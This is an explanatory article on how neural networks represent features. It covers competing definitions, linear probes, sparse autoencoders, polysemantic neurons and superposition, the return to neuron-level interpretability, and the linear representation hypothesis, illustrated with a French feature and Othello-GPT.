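# Features in Neural Networks: How Networks Represent Concepts and Compute with Them

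## What is a feature?

A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a neural network represents in its internal activity, such as a text being in French, a picture containing a curve, or a word being a verb. The term is used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by studying the computation inside it. Engineers design a network's training procedure but do not choose what the network learns, and a finished language model consists of billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers hope to divide the activity these numbers produce into features so that they can study it one property at a time.

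Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. This matters in practice because evidence that a network has a feature under one definition may not show that it has one under another.

### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying by learned weights, adding up the results and usually applying a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one position in such a list, usually the output of one nonlinear unit, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input. The activations of a layer form an activation vector, which is a point in d-dimensional space if the list has d numbers.

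Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their results back to it. Attention moves information between tokens. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token separately, and they contain the neurons in the strict sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one step of the process as a sum:

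new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) examined models whose vectors range in dimension d from 2,048 in Qwen 3.5-2B to 5,120 in Qwen 3.5-27B.

A direction in this space is a list of d numbers, and projecting an activation vector on it measures how far the vector extends in that direction. For example, in a layer with only three neurons, the direction for French might be (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. If a text produces the activation vector (2, 1, 2), its projection is the sum of the products of matching entries, 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If another text produces (2, 3, −1), its projection is 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4. By this measure, the first text is strongly French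 and the second is hardly French at all, although the first neuron has the same activation for both. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, since projecting on (0, 1, 0) returns the activation of the second neuron. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent some features (in its weak form) or all features (in its strong form) as directions.

A transformer's architecture singles out individual coordinates in some places but not in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in layers where it does. MLP layers qualify because their nonlinear function acts on each number separately. The residual stream has no comparable operation. One could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different coordinates. It therefore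 makes sense to ask what one MLP neuron stands for, but there is little reason to expect coordinate 1,207 of the residual stream to stand for anything in particular.

### Competing definitions

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage and colleagues object that this definition leaves out what made the term appealing. The same properties seem to recur in separately trained networks. Also, "cat" and "car" look like features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, but the definition counts all three.

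One remedy is to require that people can understand the property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. This definition fits the familiar examples, but it makes whether a network contains a feature depend on who examines it. AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and Elhage and colleagues do not want to rule that out as a feature. A recognisable property can also be vague. For example, it is unclear whether a French surname in an English sentence counts as French.

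Elhage and colleagues used a different definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Many vision networks have neurons that detect curves, so a curve is a feature. Some properties appear in today's networks only in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage and colleagues hope that a larger network would give each of these properties its own neuron. They concede that the definition is "slightly circular" and do not insist on it. They also don't specify how large the network must be. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that as a network grows, it may split a coarse property into finer ones. For example, a neuron for capital letters might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting on the internet. If so, which properties count as features would depend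 on the size of the network.

Much applied work uses a more operational definition. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The main advantage of this definition is that researchers can test whether a structure meets it. But finding one such structure does not show that it is the only one. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing them, may be only part of how the model represents refusal. The definition also sets no threshold for how strong or specific the effect must be.

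On the most demanding view, features are the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates this with a task that includes judging whether two faces show the same expression. An internal variable represents "same expression" if it carries that information, plays the corresponding causal role and can be wrong. Suppose both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the variable to "different". The network then gives a wrong answer, and the false value explains why. This view is hard to apply to a large model, which may not run any single clean algorithm. Several descriptions, coarse and fine, may predict the model's behaviour equally well, so some researchers place features on a spectrum from memorised cases to true computational variables.

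Part of the confusion comes from using "feature" for two things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the content of a representation (the property, such as being in French) from its vehicle (whatever in the network carries it). Researchers use the word for several kinds of vehicle, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among them. In the theory of deep learning, "feature learning" has yet another meaning. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), it refers to change in the neural tangent kernel during training. This kernel is a mathematical object with an exact definition, but it reveals little about what the network represents. It is clearest to use "feature" for the property and to call the vehicle what it is, such as a neuron or a direction.

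*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The survey uses gender as an example. Park and colleagues (2024) studied it through word pairs like "king" and "queen", while Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied gender bias in whole sentences, such as ones about a nurse. Results from one study may not apply to the other.

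### The main tools

A linear probe is a linear map trained to predict a named property from activations. Researchers collect activation vectors for labelled inputs, such as French and non-French texts, and fit the map to the labels. What the probe detects depends heavily on the counterexamples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the counterexamples are random words, the probe may detect people in general, and if they are all names of non-politicians, it may detect anything political.

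In an intervention, researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Steering adds a direction to the activation vector. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting a neuron to zero or subtracting the part of the vector that lies along a direction. Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into a run on another input, to find out what information it carries.

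A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers don't specify in advance which properties it should find. Each unit of the autoencoder, together with its direction, is called a latent. Researchers work out what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. Many papers call latents features, but whether a given latent matches a feature of the larger network is an open question.

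### Six claims about French

The claim that a language model has a French feature can mean several things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim. Higher levels require different and usually more demanding evidence, but establishing a claim at one level does not guarantee that all the lower-level claims are true.

The weakest condition is presence, which is met when some decoder, however complex, can use the activations to predict whether the text is French better than a guess made without them. A language model meets this condition nearly automatically, since the tokens themselves are French words. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the idea of representation across several sciences, gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much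 further processing to make it explicit.

Whether a property counts as readable depends on the kind of decoder used and the accuracy required. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could tell languages apart using one number per input, the projection of a final-layer activation on the direction of greatest variation. Its accuracy was 96 to 100 percent for every pair of languages tested, in two small models. A poor score on a linear probe, however, is weak evidence that a property is absent. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two features in one dimension where no linear decoder can explain more than half the variance of either, but a simple nonlinear decoder can read both almost perfectly if they are rare enough.

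Identification means finding the direction itself, which is difficult for French because so many other properties accompany it. In the Pythia family of language models, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on French text. Their probe used activations averaged over whole passages, so it could not distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. Recording the activation on every token resolved that ambiguity, but other doubts remained because the neuron also activates on French names in texts that are not in French. The researchers consider it extremely difficult to prove that any neuron responds to only one property.

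Later work with sparse autoencoders has produced more candidates for the French feature, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, should be called that. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) ranks latents by how much more active they are in one language than in nine others. In six layers of the model Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked latent for French is also one of the top two for Spanish. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports French latents for word endings and function words in earlier layers, and for sentence structure and the flow of conversation in deeper ones.

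The substitution claim is that the network behaves as before when researchers replace its activations with a sum of the proposed features. For French, a model running on the rebuilt activations would have to continue French text as well as the original does. Autoencoders vary greatly in how well they rebuild activations. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) measured fidelity (one minus the relative size of the error) at the last token of multilingual prompts, and found 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B. Editing the latents cannot change whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Even when a substitute preserves the output, it may do so through a different computation.

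To show that a feature has a causal role, researchers must change it and see the model's behaviour change as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues ablated their French neuron, setting it to zero, and measured the loss (how badly the model predicts the next token). On French text, the loss rose by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters. Ablating one neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised it by only 0.2 percent, which suggests that a single neuron contributes much less in the larger model. Deng and colleagues ablated two French latents together in Gemma 2 2B. In some layers, this impaired the model's French by more than the two separate ablations combined, while its Japanese was barely affected at any layer. *LangFIR* (2026) applied a similar test to Llama 3.1 8B and again found damage almost only in the target language, though ablating the English latents had almost no effect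 in most layers.

Steering provides evidence by changing the activations directly, though for Chinese, English and Spanish. In Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav pushed activations along a Chinese direction, and 99.4 percent of the characters in the output were Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent after a random push of the same size. The prediction should also cover what stays the same. On 200 multiple-choice questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98 percent of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92 to 80.5 percent, mostly because of badly formatted answers. Strong steering changed much more than the language, since it produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

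Explanation, at the top of the ladder, requires an account in terms of features that predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. For French, the account would include how the network computes the property from tokens, which later components read it, and how they turn it into French words. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) goes further than the French results above and gives a fragment of such an account for German. The researchers held German neurons at their average activation on English text, then separated the damage to the model's predictions that passed through later components from the damage that did not. This led them to specific three-token sequences that the model predicts well only with the help of those neurons.

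Latents can miss a causal signal that is present in the residual stream, as translation experiments by Qian and Scherrer show. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in another, then copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3 4B, where the good run was into English, this patch switched 76 to 97 percent of outputs to English. Patching in an average over many sentences also worked, which suggests that the patch supplied the language and not the content. But when the researchers added and removed the matching latents instead, English output stayed at its usual 0 to 5 percent.

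Closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, gave the opposite result. Fifty latents accounted for more than 90 percent of the difference between their activations, but patching the entire vector changed the language in only 6 or 7 percent of cases, barely above the rate without a patch. The experiments covered one token position and particular autoencoders, so the missing effect may lie elsewhere in the network, and a better autoencoder might find the missing latent. Still, a clear latent for a language can evidently be separate from the signal that sets the output language.

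### Forming a representation and using it

The lower and upper rungs differ mainly in whether the network only forms a representation or also uses it. Baker and colleagues set four criteria for an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. A state can meet the first three criteria without affecting anything. Properties can even become readable without any learning. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose result Shi and colleagues review, proved that suitable one-layer networks with random weights make every combination of the form "A and B" approximately readable by a linear map. A probe for "in French and about cooking" might therefore succeed on a network that never learned to combine the two.

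How a network uses a state also determines what counts as a mistake. Baker and colleagues point out that information alone gives no basis for saying that a state misrepresents something. The neuron that activates on a French name in an English sentence accurately carries the information "French, or connected with France". But if later layers respond to it by making French words more likely, they are using it as a sign that the text is in French, so its activation misrepresents that sentence.

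## Do single neurons stand for single concepts?

If every feature had its own neuron, as French seems to in the Pythia models, researchers could understand a network by labelling its neurons and tracing the connections between them. Neuroscientists once had a similar hope for the brain. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine", in which the activity of single cells accounts for perception. The extreme version is the "grandmother cell", which would respond only to a person's grandmother. That idea began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). Researchers later found a cell in the human brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons represent several concepts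 at once. One could also say that the cell represents a single concept, the sitcom, and disputes about artificial neurons often involve the same choice between several narrow concepts and one broad one.

### Curve detectors and privileged axes

The best early evidence that single neurons in artificial networks can stand for single concepts came from image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examined neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in a certain orientation, and as a curve rotates, one neuron's response fades while another's grows. The weights also fit the interpretation of these neurons as curve detectors. The neurons take much of their input from earlier neurons that detect lines and simpler curves in matching orientations, and later neurons use their output to detect circles and other shapes.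 The evidence for the label "curve" therefore covers what activates each neuron, how the network computes that activation and what the network does with it, while a set of images that activate the neuron would support only the first of these.

Another reason to look at single neurons is that an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so each can have its own threshold. For example, a neuron might add up its inputs, subtract 1 and replace a negative result with zero (a function called ReLU). If it receives 0.8 for the left half of a curve and 0.8 for the right half, its activation is 0.6 when both halves are present and zero when only one is. A direction spread over many neurons has no such threshold, so giving a property its own neuron can be useful when the network's task requires a sharp decision about that property.

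Researchers call the neuron axes privileged for this reason. The residual stream has no such axes, although Gurnee and colleagues note that quirks of the optimiser may still favour some of its coordinates. A privileged axis is more likely than an arbitrary one to represent a concept, but it may represent more than one.

### Random directions can look meaningful too

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. The researchers collected the images that most activated a neuron in an image classifier, then the images with the largest projections on a random direction. Within each set, the images appeared to share a theme, such as a similar shape or pose. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in the individual units. They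 compared the images by eye, so neurons may still differ from random directions in other ways. But because a random direction can also produce a coherent set of top images, such a set is weak evidence that a neuron stands for a single concept.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. Random directions also produced coherent patterns. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They argue that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and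 that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative.

Ablation experiments gave a further reason to doubt that single neurons stand for single concepts. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit of an image classifier preferred one class of image, then removed units and recorded how much performance fell. The selective units, which look most interpretable, were no more important than the others. Networks that generalised well also depended less on any single unit than networks that had memorised their training data. These results are evidence against neurons that stand for the network's output classes. They are weaker evidence against curve detectors, which would score low on class selectivity because curves occur in pictures of nearly everything.

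Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, also respond to things that seem unrelated. The most famous one, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning back to 2016 and notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon mixed selectivity.

How common polysemantic neurons are depends on how they are measured. For each class in a dataset, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) listed the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations, and counted neurons on more than one list as polysemantic. For IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the two lists overlapped by more than 60 percent. But two random lists of that length would overlap by about 30 percent, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be on both lists without having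 two meanings.

### Sparse probing in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues tested how many neurons it takes to detect a given feature. They trained linear probes on between one and 256 neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. A neuron is a candidate for a feature if a probe using only that neuron does well. The feature may instead be spread across several neurons if the probe needs them all to reach high accuracy.

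Finding the right neurons is hard because there are about 680 billion ways to choose three from a layer of 16,000. The researchers mostly avoided searching every combination by training a probe on many neurons, keeping those with the largest coefficients, retraining on those and repeating. For very small sets, they also used an optimisation method that can prove its choice is the best among the candidates left after a first filter.

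The neurons that most clearly stood for a single concept responded to properties of a whole passage, and they were mostly in the middle layers. In the one-billion-parameter model, for example, one neuron is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When the researchers set such neurons to zero, the model's predictions got worse in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere.

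Between the smallest model and the largest, the damage from ablating one French neuron fell about 40-fold, while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold, from roughly 12,000 to 524,000. This is consistent with the larger model spreading its handling of French over many more neurons, but two models are too few to establish a trend. On average across all the features, a good probe needed fewer neurons in larger models, but probes for parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number at every size.

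Neurons that detect compound words, by contrast, also respond to many unrelated phrases when tested on a wider range of text. "Social security" means something other than its two words do separately, so a model has to detect the pair. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of its words, but these neurons were also active on the unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", yet in a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples would have mislabeled the neuron.

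Several of these neurons together can still identify the phrase. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security", and each reaches 4 on different other phrases. No single neuron identifies "social security", but the three activations sum to 6 for it and to at most 4 for a phrase that activates only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated "social security" nearly perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The method suits phrases particularly well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

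A probe may need several neurons even when none of them is polysemantic. If a model had separate, monosemantic neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer, a probe for living female soccer players would do badly with one neuron and well with three. A neuron that detects one concept accurately may also respond to others. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of paper titles, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

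### Three causes of polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons can arise because a layer has too few neurons for its features, but also in two ways that involve no shortage.

One of these is rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, French and cooking. At first French lies along the first neuron and cooking along the second. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, so that French becomes (0.71, 0.71) and cooking becomes (−0.71, 0.71). A text with a French value of 3 and a cooking value of 1 gives the neurons these activations:

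first neuron = 0.71 × 3 − 0.71 × 1 ≈ 1.41

second neuron = 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 ≈ 2.83

The second neuron now responds to both French and cooking, so it is polysemantic. But the layer has two dimensions for its two features, and their directions are still at right angles, so projecting onto them returns exactly 3 and 1. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore do not prove superposition, the storage of features along overlapping directions. Accordingly, Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and a decoder can still recover the features, without referring to neurons.

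Features can be rotated without harm in the residual stream, but usually not in an MLP layer. Take a text with a French value of 1 and a cooking value of 3. The rotated activations are −1.41 and 2.83, and ReLU turns the negative number into zero. Projecting the result onto the two feature directions then gives 2 for both French and cooking, so the difference between them is lost. If each feature had its own neuron, both values would pass through ReLU unchanged. This creates an incentive during training to align features with neurons, so rotation is a better explanation for mixed coordinates in the residual stream than for mixed MLP neurons.

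Polysemantic neurons can also be accidents of initialisation. Training starts from random weights, so each feature is tied slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. Regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights or activations) or noise during training can reinforce this difference until a feature depends on one neuron, and two features may end up on the same one. If n features are each assigned at random to one of d neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2d). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about five pairs, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues (2024) proved that a constant fraction of such collisions can persist, leaving polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

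If there are more features than neurons and each feature activates at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. A network can also leave some features out. In the models that *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analysed, many features received either a full dimension or none, depending on how much they mattered for the loss.

The compound-word result fits the shortage explanation well, but the sum of three neurons doesn't prove it, because features at right angles to each other but rotated relative to the neurons can also be read as weighted sums of mixed neurons. The stronger argument is that a language has far more common phrases than a layer has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights combined with large negative biases in the first quarter of the layers. Toy models of superposition use this combination to suppress small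 unwanted activations.

### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

Researchers can also try to train networks with fewer polysemantic neurons, rather than untangling them afterwards. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared two ways of doing this on small artificial tasks. The first penalised the neurons' total activation, but a weak penalty left them polysemantic and a strong one harmed performance. The second started training with negative biases, which made neurons harder to activate. The resulting neurons were about as monosemantic as those produced by the best penalty, with no loss in performance.

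Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead restricted the connections by training language models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. For simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that each task did not need. In one task, the model had to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. One component detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the string.

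At a fixed size, a model with more zero weights is easier to interpret but less capable, and it takes far more compute to match the capability of an ordinary model. Making the models larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in current language models.

Getting cleaner neurons may not always require special training. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reported that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated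 things either. Their neurons covered coarser categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of neurons forced the original network to mix concepts.

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, also withdrew one of that paper's main examples. The paper had said that the network appeared to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata re-examined the example and found that no later neuron uses that combination.

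### The return to neurons in language models

Cammarata argues that language models are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project classed only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

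Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without the intermediate step, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

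Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in these blocks to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time.

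That accuracy, however, comes from comparisons with random text, which makes the test fairly easy. A description such as "wealth inequality" could pass even if the neuron responded to politics in general, much as a probe for politicians can succeed by detecting people. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73 percent of the ablation damage that could be undone. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

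Neurons can also seem more specific to single concepts when researchers examine how they affect the output. A neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a question about a password-cracking program and on a question about the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

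People can disagree about whether "John" is a concept or only a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the same issue for inputs. A neuron that responds to a word with two senses can count as polysemantic, even though it may only be detecting the word.

Neurons also have practical uses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder latents can. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but needed no training.

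Some of the apparent cleanness may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which is still well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if nearly all of these neurons have one clear function, explaining a single prediction of the largest model could mean following hundreds of thousands of them.

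## Are concepts represented as directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of neuron activations. Projecting a layer's activations onto a direction gives a single number, so a concept can be easy to read from the layer even when no single neuron represents it. The idea goes back to earlier research on word vectors. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

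### Word analogies

Early neural language models gave each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that some relations between words corresponded to roughly constant differences between their vectors:

king − queen ≈ man − woman

If this holds generally, a single vector represents the change from male to female, and adding it to the vector for "uncle" should give roughly the vector for "aunt".

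Researchers tested the idea with analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They computed b − a + c from the words' vectors and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the projection of one vector on another after both are scaled to length one. According to Lee and colleagues, a set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75 percent on such analogy tests, but less than 30 percent on BATS, a larger collection. The evidence for linear structure therefore depended heavily on which words and relations the test included.

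### The weak and strong hypotheses

The hypothesis has a weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, and a strong form, that they represent all features this way. Lee and colleagues credit this distinction to Smith (2024). A single feature that a network uses but does not represent as a direction would refute the strong form. Lee and colleagues list several candidates, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

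The weak hypothesis is safer but hard to test. One good example establishes it, and no counterexample can refute it, because it covers only some features. It also predicts little. A model with a direction for gender may still lack one for sarcasm, and another model may lack one for gender.

To get a claim that can fail, Lee and colleagues add a measure of error and a tolerance to the four things they want every claim to specify (model, location, feature and dataset). The feature then counts as linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

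average error of (W × activation vector + b) ≤ tolerance

One such claim would be that a linear map can identify French at layer 12 of a certain model, on a certain collection of web pages, with an error rate of at most 2 percent. Whether the network uses the representation is a separate question, which researchers must test by intervening. Two researchers who choose different tolerances could still reach opposite verdicts from the same data, but they would know that the tolerance explains the disagreement.

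The direction for a concept can differ even between two versions of one model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B before and after reinforcement learning. In both versions, a single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly, but the directions from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so the direction had changed substantially but was still related to the original. The study used only 400 questions. A classifier given only the questions' vocabulary did nearly as well, so the direction may have more to do with wording than with reasoning.

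### Othello-GPT

One of the best-known tests of the hypothesis uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player flips the opponent's discs to their own colour by enclosing a line of them between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from the moves so far. The model, which has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, received only lists of moves such as "A4", with no information about the board or the rules.

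Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this well and linear probes did it badly, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe but changed the labels. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Accuracy rose to about 99 percent by the middle layers:

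| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer tested | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8 percent accuracy. A linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37 percent accuracy.

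A small example shows how the choice of labels can matter this much. Suppose one direction has the value 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another has the value 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if the two values are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white if they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No linear probe can separate black discs from white ones, because the two black points and the two white points have the same average, (0, 0). A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the two values.

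To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues edited the board representation. For example, they flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 test positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusts activations using a nonlinear probe, left 0.12 errors for flipping and 0.11 for erasing.

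Directions also make it easier to trace where information comes from. Since each component only adds to the residual stream, the stream's projection onto a direction is the sum of one contribution from each component. Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how the model finds empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which moves have been played, and a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8 percent accuracy before this step and 98.9 percent immediately after it.

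The board representation does not account for everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. Editing the board representation still worked in this phase, leaving 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The researchers suggest that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

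Later studies extended the result to other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even in a one-layer Othello model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy. Their result is further evidence that such models represent the board, but not that they do so linearly.

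A linear probe may fail because researchers chose the wrong feature. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it, though someone looking at the board would naturally describe the discs as black and white. Nanda and colleagues give another example from physics. If a network that calculates gravity stores the square of the distance between two objects, one could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

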